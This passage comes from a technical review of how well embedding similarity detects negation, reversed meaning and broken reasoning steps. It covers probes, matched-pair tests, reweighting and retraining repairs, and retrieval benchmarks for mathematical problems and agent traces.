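*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, suggests the opposite. It made the same kinds of edit to English sentences and tested 29 encoders. An encoder failed when it placed a sentence at least as close to the altered copy as to a true paraphrase. Failures were most common with antonyms (31%) and negation (29%), followed by role swaps (21%) and broader terms (9%).

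The two tests and NevIR each set a different task. To compare them, it helps to consider how an encoder that ignored the word "not" would score on each.

| Test | Condition for success | Score if the encoder ignores "not" | Scores on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michail and colleagues | A translation is closer to the original than to its negation | About 50% | 77–84% on average |
| Li and colleagues | A sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to its negation | Near 0% | 71% on average |
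| van den Elsen and colleagues | Each of two questions is closer to its own document than to the other | 0% | 6.5–39% |

In ALEE, both English candidates have nearly the same wording, and the translation gives neither much of an advantage. An encoder passes if the translation is even slightly closer to the original than to the negation, for example with cosines of 0.951 and 0.950. Michail and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't assess the absolute scores. ALEE therefore doesn't contradict the observation that sentences have high cosines with their negations.

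Li and colleagues require the "not" to move the vector further than a complete rewording does. This probably explains why negation drops from the easiest edit to one of the hardest. Adding "not" changes very little of the wording, so the negated copy starts out closer to the original than most competing sentences. A role swap that passes through a parser and a generator often changes more words, which makes it easier to reject in their test. In ALEE, an extra "not" is easier to detect because nothing in the translation corresponds to it, while a swapped sentence can still match the translation word for word.

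LaBSE's performance depends heavily on the paraphrases that the edited sentences are compared with. It comes second of 17 encoders in ALEE, which resembles its training task. The English test by Li and colleagues uses a score that combines the share of correct rankings with the AUROC. When the paraphrases keep most of the original words, LaBSE scores 0.97, the best of all 29 encoders. When they share far fewer words with the original, its score falls to 0.54 and at least 13 encoders beat it. The kinds of edit are the same in both cases, but they move LaBSE's vectors further than a light rewording does and less far than a heavy one.

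Encoders do worst on NevIR, even though it contains no paraphrase. Like EmbedNum-1K, it pairs questions with answers, so the embeddings have to capture both the edit and which question it is relevant to. Encoders do much better when the task is only identifying which of two sentences means the same as a third.

Comparing solutions with a reference trace is most like the English test with heavy rewording. The reference is the original, the broken trace is the altered copy, and a sound solution by another route is the paraphrase. The best encoder in that test, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80. Solutions are usually longer than the test's sentences, though, and length makes the task harder. In ALEE, accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs on WMT24++ and by 16% on BOUQuET, although the edit still changed only one sentence.

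## Whether the information is missing from the vector or lost in the score

When a sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.98, the vector may not record the "not" at all, or it may record it in a way that hardly affects the cosine. Only a different encoder can help in the first case, but a better way of comparing the vectors might be enough in the second.

A made-up encoder with three dimensions shows how cosine similarity can miss a negation that the vector records. The first number represents topic, the second whether the statement is affirmed or denied, and the third style of wording. A statement gets (10, 1, 0), its negation (10, −1, 0) and a paraphrase (10, 1, 3). The negation's cosine with the original is 0.98 and the paraphrase's is 0.96, so the negation is wrongly scored as closer in meaning. This happens because the rewording moves the vector by 3, while the negation moves it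 by only 2. But the sign of the second number always separates affirmed statements from denied ones.

### Probes, difference vectors and matched pairs

Real vectors keep a lot of detail. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to reconstruct texts from their embeddings and recovered substantial portions. But a reconstruction can recover most of a text and still miss a single "not", so each kind of edit needs its own test.

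One such test is a probe, a small classifier trained on a fixed encoder's vectors to find out whether they contain some piece of information. If a probe can pick out negated sentences that weren't in its training data, their vectors must differ from those of other sentences in some consistent way. Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) used probes in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* to recover individual numbers from their vectors. They trained each probe on 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the rest. Even word2vec, which has only static vectors, encoded size accurately up to 1,000. BERT was less exact. A probe picking the largest of five numbers between 0 and 9,999 from BERT's vectors was right 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Probes also failed on numbers outside their training range, so one trained on small sums might not work on large ones.

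Another method is to subtract a sentence's vector from that of its edited copy. If the encoder doesn't capture the edit, the difference is close to zero. If the differences for many sentences point in roughly the same direction, the encoder represents the edit consistently, and a probe can use that direction.

A matched-pair test uses the cosine itself and holds lexical overlap equal between pairs that agree in meaning and pairs that do not. If agreeing pairs still get higher scores, the vectors must contain information about the difference in meaning, and unequal wording was masking it in other tests. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the information could be missing or cosine could be giving it too little weight, so a probe would be the next step.

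Probes can find a good deal of information that cosine similarity misses. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 30 characters and recorded the models' internal vectors during the conversations. They then tried to identify the character from the vectors, using either a linear probe or the nearest neighbours by cosine.

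| Model | Cosine neighbours | Cosine neighbours in ten directions chosen with the probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The figures are AUROCs. With shuffled labels the probe scored 0.50, which is chance, so it doesn't succeed merely by fitting whatever labels it is given. Keeping only the ten most useful directions, out of thousands, closed much of the gap, which suggests that the other directions were obscuring the character. The gap was much smaller for the sentiment of single sentences, at 0.03 to 0.09. These are chat models, so the result may not carry over to text encoders.

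Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared two vectors for the same sentence: the average of its token vectors and the vector of a special marker token. In Electra, a relative of BERT, the two vectors were nearly at right angles, but classifiers did about equally well with either on a range of linguistic tasks. In RoBERTa, also related to BERT, the two were close together, but classifiers' results with them differed greatly. Cosine similarity was therefore a poor guide to how much information the two vectors shared.

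### A direction for negation

*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 dimensions of BERT's embeddings that strongly track negation. More evidence comes from image-text models such as CLIP, which have one encoder for captions and another for images. Training brings the vectors of a caption and its image close together, so a user can search for images with a sentence. These models are known for ignoring negation, so a search for a dog that is not on the grass tends to return dogs on grass.

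Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear probe on the internal vectors of CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer, the probe distinguished negated captions from the originals at least 99% of the time in all three versions of CLIP tested. The researchers then shifted the vectors of negated queries along the probe's direction during an image search. This raised the share of queries with a correct top result from 44.9% to 54.3% without retraining CLIP.

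However, the probe was most accurate in the middle layers, while a similarity score uses only the final embedding. The probe may also have learned to detect little more than words like "no" and "without".

In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used CLIP's final embeddings. For dozens of everyday objects, they subtracted the embedding of the object's name from the embedding of "not" followed by the name. The resulting difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.62 with each other, while unrelated directions would average about 0. They were fairly long, at 31% of the length of an embedding. When the researchers ranked images by this "not" direction alone, an image without the object ranked above one with it 70% of the time.

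With the full embedding of a query such as "no dog", CLIP ranked the images correctly only 11% of the time. The object's name moves the query towards images of the object much more than "no" moves it away. Five versions of CLIP with further training, most of it aimed at negation, scored between 9% and 19%. But scoring each image for the object alone and then reversing the score outside the encoder gave the correct order 89% of the time. CLIP's vectors clearly contain the negation, but the similarity score doesn't reflect it.

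Information recorded in the vector can also favor the wrong results. For queries of the form "neither A nor B", the researchers removed the part of the vector that the names A and B account for and ranked images by what remained. The correct images ranked higher only 17% of the time, so giving this part more weight would make the search worse.

Checking reasoning also requires identifying which statement is negated. "x is even and y is not" and "x is not even and y is" both contain one "not", so a probe that only detects negation can't tell them apart. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested this with models that match text to audio. In one of them, moving the negation from one sound to another left the similarity at 0.90, and the embeddings captured which sounds a query mentions better than which one it rules out. These results are also based on similarity scores, so a probe might still find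 the difference.

### Frias's matched pairs

Scott Frias ran a matched-pair test on text encoders in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Reversals usually keep most of the original's words and restatements don't, so an ordinary test set mixes meaning with wording. On such a set, an encoder that responds mostly to wording will score nearly all the reversals as closer to the original than the restatements.

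The remedy is a 2 × 2 design that crosses meaning with wording, so each original text gets four variants. Here is an invented example for the instruction "Subtract the 18 pens that Mia gave away."

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Deduct the 18 pens that Mia gave away." | "Whatever she handed to friends comes off her total." |
| Opposite meaning | "Add the 18 pens that Mia gave away." | "Whatever she handed to friends still counts towards her total." |

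Both close variants change one word of the original, and both distant variants share no words with it. An ordinary test set would contain only the close variant with the opposite meaning and the distant variant with the same meaning.

Frias built 80 pairs this way, from ten original texts for each of two tasks. The tasks were to decide whether two hypotheses are really the same and whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Frias balanced the overlap before running any encoder on the texts, then tested nine configurations of seven encoders on both tasks, for 18 combinations of configuration and task.

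| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distant, same meaning vs close, opposite meaning (the ordinary design) | 0.000–0.040 |
| Same vs opposite meaning at equal overlap | 0.440–0.815 |
| Close paraphrase vs close reversal, two best encoders | 0.79–0.90 |
| Close vs distant wording at equal meaning | 0.975–1.000 |

Under the ordinary design, the AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations. In each of these, the conflicting pair scored higher than the agreeing pair in all 100 comparisons. When the overlap was equal, the same encoders had a median AUROC of about 0.73 on one task and 0.74 on the other, so the inversion depended on how the test set was built.

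The same effect initially misled Frias during the study. In an early result, restatements moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as reversals did in all 180 cases. Frias withdrew the claim after noticing that the reversals shared far more words with the originals than the restatements did. When word overlap was equal, reversals moved the embedding further than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

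The vectors from the two best encoders, bge and mxbai, evidently contain information about a reversal, and even cosine similarity reflects it when the wording is equally close. Other encoders scored near chance. One of them, the configuration used in a deployed guard that Frias also audited, scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other. For these encoders, the matched pairs don't show whether the information is missing from the vector or lost in the score.

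In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) provide similar evidence from a larger set of real edits. They took Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual correction and paraphrased each one by translating it into German and back. They wanted to find contradictions, so they counted it as a failure when cosine similarity placed a paraphrase closer to its own source than to the other version of the sentence. This happened for nearly 99% of 3,932 test queries, which would be a success if the goal were to check that meaning was preserved. Most of the edits changed a number, so the encoder must have kept some trace of that number.

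However, the comparison favours cosine, because Banerjee and Usbeck kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalised word. A paraphrase therefore usually shares the decisive word with its source but not with the edited sentence. A sound solution that took a different route from the reference would not have this advantage over a broken copy of the reference.

### Why no single threshold worked

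An encoder that ranks matched pairs well can classify them poorly with a fixed threshold. Suppose, with invented scores, that pairs with similar wording get 0.97 if they agree and 0.93 if they conflict, while pairs with different wording get 0.70 if they agree and 0.60 if they conflict. The agreeing pair scores higher at each level of overlap. But a threshold of 0.95 rejects the agreeing pair with different wording, and a threshold of 0.65 accepts the conflicting pair with similar wording. Balanced accuracy is 0.75 in both cases, and no other threshold does better.

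In Frias's data, the best threshold for close wording differed from the best one for distant wording by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Using the best single threshold for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. Frias also tried five thresholds from existing software and vendor advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, the default of a filter for redundant documents. With these thresholds, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700 across all encoders and tasks, with a median of 0.525.

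The study has only 10 pairs in each cell of its design, so most of the confidence intervals for a single level of overlap include 0.5. For bge's best result, an AUROC of 0.90, the interval runs from 0.73 to 1.00. Frias also singled out the two best encoders after seeing the results, so their scores are probably slightly too high. One annotator labeled the texts, which one language model wrote for a single project. The texts imitate short software and clinical instructions, and none is a chain of reasoning. The contrast between 0.000 and 0.73 is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but the exact scores may not carry over to mathematical traces.

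These results support one premise of the argument against relying on closeness, that encoders place texts with similar wording close together. Cosine separated close from distant wording almost perfectly. The results weaken another premise, that the check uses only closeness. People have chosen to build checks that way, but where a vector records an error, a check could be built to look for it. Several researchers have tried to build such checks for negation.

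### Repairs

The least invasive repair leaves the encoder alone and gives some dimensions more weight. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, proposed such a method and later named it a semantic adapter. It learns from triples of a text, a paraphrase and a negated version. Let t, p and n be their vectors, scaled to length 1. Dimension k helps to rank the paraphrase above the negation by

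$$d_k = t_k p_k - t_k n_k .$$

Cao averages this over all triples, divides by the largest average to get $\bar d_k$, and multiplies each dimension of the embedding by

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar d_k}}{\sum_i e^{a \bar d_i}},$$

where a controls how strong the effect is. In the three-dimensional example at the start of this section, only the dimension for affirmed or denied has a positive average, so it gets the largest weight. With a = 2, the paraphrase's cosine becomes 0.93 and the negation's falls to almost −1.

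Real encoders improve less. Cao had eight of them choose between a paraphrase and a negation of the same sentence. Reweighting raised their average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation of their scores with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. The same weights raised average accuracy only from 58.6% to 61.0% on SemAntoNeg, a harder test that combines negations with antonyms and has three options per question. New weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised it to 73.7%.

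Cao never changed the encoders, so this is good evidence that text embeddings contain more information about negation than cosine similarity uses. The weak transfer suggests that simple and complex negations depend on partly different dimensions. A check on reasoning would have to detect many more kinds of error, and might need separate weights for each.

Retraining the encoder has a larger effect. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. They then used contrastive training to move each sentence's embedding closer to those of its hedged versions and further from those of its negations. The cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt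 that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The encoder's score on NevIR, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8.1% to 40.6%.

After this training, the encoder's scores on other tasks fell, from 43.1 to 35.8 on standard retrieval and from 43.7 to 36.9 on clustering. The training would also cause problems in mathematics. It treats "I will probably go to school" as a good match for "I will go to school", but showing that n is probably prime does not prove that n is prime.

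Training on one kind of edit also does little to improve sensitivity to others. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) trained the same base encoder on negated sentences and measured how sensitive its scores were to various translation errors.

| Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
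| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced number | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled words | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Sensitivity to negation more than quadrupled. Sensitivity to antonyms also rose, probably because some training sentences contained them. Sensitivity to numbers and word order, which matter just as much in a calculation, hardly changed.

Researchers can also train a second encoder just to detect contradictions. *SparseCL* (2024) does this by rewarding difference vectors that are concentrated in a few dimensions when two texts contradict each other. The idea is that a contradiction changes one thing a lot, while a paraphrase changes many things a little. Banerjee and Usbeck's MOLDCAST describes each text by a few learned values and raises the score when two texts' values are far apart. Both methods greatly outperformed cosine similarity on two test sets written by GPT-4.

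Much of that success had little to do with comparing texts. Banerjee and Usbeck replaced the learned vector of every query with the average over all queries, so the learned part of the score depended only on the passage. Across three test sets, MOLDCAST kept 79 to 95% of its advantage over cosine, and SparseCL kept 28 to 79%. Both methods had learned to recognise the style of GPT-4's contradictions. A probe for broken reasoning could go wrong in the same way if a language model plants the errors in its training data, because the probe may learn how that model edits text.

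Frias tested whether simple repairs still work on text by a different author. One repair gave the check lexical overlap as a second input, so that it could adjust for the higher cosine expected from pairs that share many words. Frias fitted this check to the balanced pairs and tried it on two older sets of altered instructions, the second written in a separate session with no access to the project's texts or code. The check scored 0.750 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, where guessing gives 0.5. Frias had predicted at least 0.70 on the second set.

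The relation between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. In the first, faithful rewrites shared 11% to 50% of their words with the original, usually less than the altered instructions did. In the second, they shared 6% to 79%, so overlap no longer helped to interpret the cosine. Using mxbai with the old threshold did no better than guessing on either set.

The second set contains only 30 altered instructions and 10 faithful ones, so every score on it is uncertain. A cross-encoder trained to recognise contradictions also did poorly on it, with its AUROC falling from 0.831 on the first set to 0.533. Embeddings are therefore not the only method that fails to carry over to another author's writing.

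## How embeddings compare whole solutions

Most of the tests so far compared single sentences. A solution can have dozens of steps but still gets only one vector, so the longer the solution, the less a single wrong step affects the vector.

### One wrong step in twenty

Suppose an encoder embeds each of a trace's 20 steps separately, scales each step vector to length 1, and uses the mean of these vectors, which has length 0.8, as the embedding of the trace. If a broken version replaces one step and has a cosine of 0.9 with the original, the two step vectors lie √(2 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.447 apart, so the mean moves by 0.447/20, or 0.022. Even if the mean moves at right angles to its old direction, the embeddings of the sound and broken traces still have a cosine of about 0.9996.

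In general, for k steps, a mean of length L, and a cosine of c between the two versions of the step, the cosine between the traces falls short of 1 by at most about

$$\frac{1-c}{k^2L^2}.$$

Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the gap to a quarter. In the 20-step trace, the cosine is at least about 0.992 even if the replacement points in the opposite direction from the original step.

A sound trace that rewords all 20 steps would usually score lower than the broken trace. If each reworded step has a cosine of 0.9 with its original and the changes point in unrelated directions, the whole reworded trace has a cosine of about 0.99 with the original. Any threshold that accepts this rewording also accepts the broken trace, which scores 0.9996.

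The length of the mean depends on how much the steps differ. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive a relation that amounts to

$$L^2 = \frac{1+(k-1)\bar c}{k},$$

where $\bar c$ is the average cosine between two steps. A length of 0.8 with 20 steps implies an average of about 0.62, which seems plausible for steps that all concern one problem. Gao and colleagues argue that variety within texts, more than length, makes the embeddings of different texts crowd together. For near-copies, however, length matters on its own. If the steps are all alike, L is close to 1 and the broken trace scores even higher.

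This calculation treats a solution's vector as the average of separately embedded steps. Encoders that read the whole text at once can behave differently, because changing a step also alters the token vectors around it. To test the averaging model on such an encoder, Gao and colleagues joined groups of ten sentences from research papers and embedded each group as one text. As the model predicts, the more the sentences differed from each other, the further the group's vector was from the vectors of its sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Averaging is therefore a reasonable rough model, but this test did not measure how far one altered sentence moves the vector.

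The effect of length also varies between encoders. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and measured the average cosine similarity between different comments. As length increased from 10 words to 150, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. With some encoders, a similarity threshold chosen on short traces may therefore accept many more unrelated pairs of long ones.

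This effect had previously misled Liu. An earlier study had found that conservative Reddit users' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to liberal users' comments. But the conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until about then. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained.

### Graded exam solutions

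In June 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich tested embeddings on 992 handwritten exam solutions to four thermodynamics problems in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*. The students' solutions contained real errors and many different approaches, and human graders scored all of them. A language model transcribed each solution in five ways, with instructions not to correct or grade anything. The researchers embedded the transcriptions with nine methods, including an OpenAI encoder and two language models specialised in mathematics.

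If embeddings captured what graders look for, solutions with similar embeddings would have similar scores. The table shows the best rank correlation between embedding similarity and score similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. It also shows the lowest standard deviation of scores within clusters of solutions with similar embeddings.

| Transcription | Best rank correlation | Lowest standard deviation within clusters |
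|---|---|---|
| Plain text, as written | 0.142 | 2.88 points |
| LaTeX formulas | 0.172 | 2.80 points |
| Formulas narrated in words | 0.182 | 2.55 points |
| Narrative of the solution | 0.190 | 2.72 points |
| Structured summary | 0.198 | 2.72 points |

Solutions with more similar embeddings consistently had closer scores, but the relation was weak. Even the most similar pairs differed in score by nearly as much as arbitrary pairs did. Describing the work in words helped a little, and the choice among the better encoders hardly mattered.

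The clusters mixed good and bad solutions. In the ten best configurations, the highest and lowest scores in a cluster were 7 to 9 points apart on average. These results are optimistic, because the researchers used the scores to choose the number of clusters. The best configuration split the roughly 250 solutions to each problem into an average of 47 clusters, and more than a quarter of the solutions were in clusters of fewer than five.

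Scores don't fully reflect which mistakes a student made, though. Two students can lose the same number of points for unrelated mistakes, and an encoder that captured the mistakes perfectly would place their solutions far apart. A low correlation therefore shows that a solution's neighbours are a poor guide to its grade, but it doesn't prove that the embeddings miss errors.

To find out what the embeddings were responding to, the researchers wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. They then wrote three flawed variants of each, with nearly the same wording. The last column below gives the result for an engine that takes in 100 joules at 400 kelvin and releases heat at 300 kelvin.

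| Version | Formula for the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Q(1 − T_cold/T_hot), absolute temperatures | 25 joules |
| Wrong scale | The same formula, temperatures in Celsius | 79 joules |
| Reversed ratio | Q(1 − T_hot/T_cold) | −33 joules |
| Released heat mistaken for work | Q × T_cold/T_hot | 75 joules |

The OpenAI encoder's vectors for the 20 statements formed five groups by wording, each with one correct statement and its three flawed variants. An expert would instead group the statements by physics, with the correct ones together and each kind of mistake in its own group. The researchers compare the encoder's grouping to that of physics novices, who tend to sort problems by surface features, while experts sort them by principle.

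The comparison is apt, but the evidence is a plot of 20 sentences embedded with one encoder. The wording also varies much more between groups than within them. The matched-pair tests showed that such a design can hide information about meaning that the vectors contain.

### Equivalent problems among look-alikes

Mathematicians often state the same problem in very different words, which allows larger tests of whether encoders capture more than wording. *MathNet* (Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MathNet-Retrieve, a search benchmark built from competition problems. For each problem, a language model wrote equivalent versions with light, medium and heavy disguise, as well as near-misses that keep most of the wording but change the mathematics.

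One original problem asks for all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, d + 1 is either prime or another divisor of n. The light disguise renames the variables, and the heavy disguise is about a theatre manager who arranges n seats in rows. A near-miss looks like the original but has d² dividing n + 1.

The encoder receives the original and ranks 117,088 problems by cosine similarity. These are the results for Google's gemini-embedding-001:

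| Disguise of the target | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 11.4% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Medium | 2.5% | 77.1% | 91.6% |
| Heavy | 0.01% | 9.3% | 53.7% |
| Average | 4.6% | 59.0% | 80.7% |

The other leading encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, ranked the target first 5.9% of the time on average and in the top five 54.5% of the time. Both encoders usually rank the target near the top of a very large collection, but seldom first.

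The scoring exaggerates the failure because all three equivalents are in the collection, but only one counts as the target at a time. When the target is the theatre problem, an encoder gets no credit for ranking the version with renamed variables first, although that version is also equivalent. The two easier versions and about three near-misses can also fill the top five, which probably explains why the heavily disguised version appears so much more often in the top ten than in the top five.

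Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, repeated the test with 500 of the problems and recorded what each encoder ranked first. If any equivalent version counts as correct, the Gemini encoder put a true equivalent first for about 15% of the problems, a near-miss for 84% and some other problem for 1%. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B the figures were 10%, 89% and 1%. An encoder that found the equivalents and near-misses but picked among them at random would put an equivalent first about half the time, so both encoders clearly favour the near-misses.

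One problem asks for which n the sum √(x−1) + √(x−2) + … + √(x−n) is less than x for every real x ≥ n. The top five results were:

| Rank | Cosine | Candidate | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | Same text, with "less than" changed to "greater than" | No |
| 2 | 0.840 | Product instead of sum | No |
| 3 | 0.831 | Medium disguise | Yes |
| 4 | 0.821 | Light disguise, with new variable names and a summation sign | Yes |
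| 5 | 0.816 | Cube roots instead of square roots | No |

The benchmark is deliberately hard in this way. In at least 95% of the misses, the top-ranked candidate was closer in wording to the query than the target was. Rashid and Kellis describe this pattern as "retrieved but not ranked". The description fits the light disguises, where the target was in the top ten at least 95% of the time. But with heavy disguises, the target was in the top ten only 55% of the time for the Gemini encoder and 21% for Qwen.

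Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*, tested whether embeddings reflect equivalence, using 270 pairs of equivalent statements from different branches of mathematics. In set theory, for example, the identity map sends each element of a set to itself. In category theory, it is the arrow that leaves every other arrow unchanged when the two are combined. The competing candidates were the other statements in the collection, many of which share the query's vocabulary, rather than near-misses written for the test.

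The best existing encoder, Octen-Embedding-8B, ranked the right partner first 25.0% of the time and in the top five 62.8% of the time. Guessing would rank the right partner first about 0.2% of the time, so the embeddings capture a good deal of equivalence. But statements still tended to cluster by branch of mathematics, and another encoder from the same period ranked the right partner first only 2.8% of the time.

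Ye and colleagues improved results somewhat by using contrastive training to bring together about 118,000 statements in ordinary language and their formal versions in the proof-checking language Lean. Octen's first-place score rose from 25.0% to 28.9%, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's rose from 17.0% to 27.2%. But both encoders got worse at finding duplicate questions on a mathematics forum, possibly because the training had made them too specialised.

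### Traces of agents at work

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also leave traces. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a system of cooperating agents five times on each of nine questions. Human annotators confirmed that the five traces for each question were similar. For each trace, the researchers then checked how many of the other four ranked in the top ten by embedding similarity. The share was 13.3% with one small encoder and 22.2% with another. A random ranking would give about 23%, because the top ten covers 10 of the 44 other traces. However, the study is tiny, and all 45 traces come from one system, so they may share a format that hides the differences between questions.

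Rashid and Kellis ran a larger test with 336 traces from a simulated household, where an agent does tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge. Given a new task, an encoder should find a trace that follows the same procedure with a different object. The table shows how often the top result met each of three definitions of a correct match.

| Definition of a correct match | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
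|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same procedure, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same procedure, different object and location | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

The results below chance show that a shared object strongly raises similarity, but they don't show that encoders ignore the procedure. Rashid and Kellis go a little too far in interpreting them as evidence that encoders follow literal words instead of the structure of a task. Under the stricter definitions, traces with the same procedure and the same object stay in the collection but count as wrong. An ideal encoder would also score below chance, because it would rank these traces first as the closest matches.

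### What reranking recovers

If the right item is in the top ten but not first, a slower method can pick it out. In reranking, a language model reads the query together with the ten candidates and chooses one. Like a cross-encoder, it can compare the inequality signs directly. Rashid and Kellis tried three language models and measured the share of the possible improvement that each achieved:

$$\frac{\text{first place after} - \text{first place before}}{\text{top ten} - \text{first place before}}$$

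The models recovered 5% to 63% of the gap in mathematics and 43% to 76% for the household traces. With the Gemini encoder's candidates, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 58.1% of the gap for lightly disguised problems, raising the share of targets ranked first from 12% to about 62%.

Haiku recovered only 5.4% of the gap for heavily disguised problems, but this figure understates how often it chose an equivalent problem. The queries and candidates were the same as in the lightly disguised test, and only the target changed, so choosing the lightly disguised version now counted as an error. Adding the correct choices from both tests suggests that about 65% of Haiku's choices were true equivalents, compared with 15% for the encoder alone. A model that could read the texts side by side could therefore avoid most of the encoder's ranking errors.

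Some of the improvement may come from memorization. With heavy disguises, one of the three models scored about 20 points higher on famous competitions than on other sources, though the other two showed no clear difference. Reranking also can't recover a target outside the top ten, and with Qwen the target was outside the top ten for 79% of the heavily disguised problems. Replacing the language model with a simple measure of shared wording made the mathematics results worse or left them unchanged, but it improved the household results, where similar tasks tend to use the same verbs.

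### Missing an equivalence and missing an error

A check that compares solutions with a reference can reject sound solutions that look different from the reference, or accept copies of it that contain errors. An encoder can have either fault without the other. If it gave every distinct text an unrelated vector, any wrong sign would change the vector, but a reworded solution would be no closer to the reference than an unrelated text. If it encoded only the topic, it would treat all solutions to the pens problem as equivalent, including the broken ones.

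The test by Ye and colleagues mainly measures whether embeddings recognise equivalence. MathNet-Retrieve also requires them to distinguish near-misses, because the equivalent problem has to rank above the near-miss. When it ranks below, the new variable names may have moved its vector too far from the original problem's, or the flipped inequality may have moved the near-miss's vector too little. The ranking alone can't show which.

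A step in a solution is wrong only in relation to the premises and the steps before it, so a near-miss isn't an error in itself. A problem with its inequality reversed, for instance, is a different problem and may be a perfectly good one. Alshammari and colleagues give the example of x² + y² = 1, which is equivalent to √(a² + b²) = 1 but not to x + y = 1, and they report that encoders often place x + y = 1 closer to it. The equation x + y = 1 is fine as a problem, but it doesn't follow from x² + y² = 1, since x = 0.6 and y = 0.8 satisfy x² + y² = 1 but add up to 1.4.

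Cosine similarity wouldn't show whether one step follows from another even if the encoder recognised every equivalence, because it is the same in either order and many sound steps work in only one direction. For example, x = 2 implies x² = 4, but x² = 4 doesn't imply x = 2, since x could be −2.

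## Detecting errors from patterns across steps

A check can avoid the dilution in long solutions by embedding each step separately. In the earlier example of a 20-step trace, the two whole traces had a cosine of 0.9996, while the wrong step and the right one had a cosine of 0.9. The check can also compare the steps with the problem and with each other, so it may not need a reference trace. A step that resembles nothing before it may be unsupported, and a model that is making no progress may keep repeating the same idea. Real errors often affect later steps, so they could leave a pattern across the steps even where no single vector looks unusual.

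Researchers have looked for such patterns since at least 2022. Some scores are very high, but their meaning depends on whether the labels mark sound reasoning or something easier to detect, such as a right answer or a repeated sentence.

### ROSCOE and its planted errors

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores for step-by-step reasoning, most of them calculated from embeddings. The central one measures how well a step aligns with the problem. For a step $h_i$ and problem sentences $s_1, \dots, s_T$, it is

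$$\text{r-align}(h_i \to s) = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}.$$

A step's score is its cosine similarity to the most similar sentence in the problem, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers call the average over all steps faithfulness, though it is closer to groundedness.

As an example with invented cosines, suppose "5 × 12 = 60" has a cosine of 0.70 with "Mia buys 5 packs of 12 pens", and "60 − 18 = 42" has a cosine of 0.60 with "She gives away 18". The alignments are then 0.85 and 0.80, which average 0.825. If swapping the terms of the subtraction lowers the second cosine to 0.59, the average falls only to 0.8225. A trace that only copied the problem would get the maximum score of 1.

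ROSCOE also uses the same vectors in a repetition score, which is based on the two most similar steps in a trace, and in Info-Chain, which compares one vector for the whole problem with one for the whole trace. A few ROSCOE scores don't use embeddings. One of these comes from a model that takes two sentences together as input and estimates the probability that they contradict each other.

To test the scores, the researchers took correct solutions and explanations from six datasets and used a program to edit half of them. Its 12 rules included repeating, removing or negating a step, inserting a step from another problem, and replacing or shuffling numbers. The label therefore records whether the program edited a trace. The researchers report Somers' D, which equals twice the AUROC minus 1, so the figures below are converted to AUROC.

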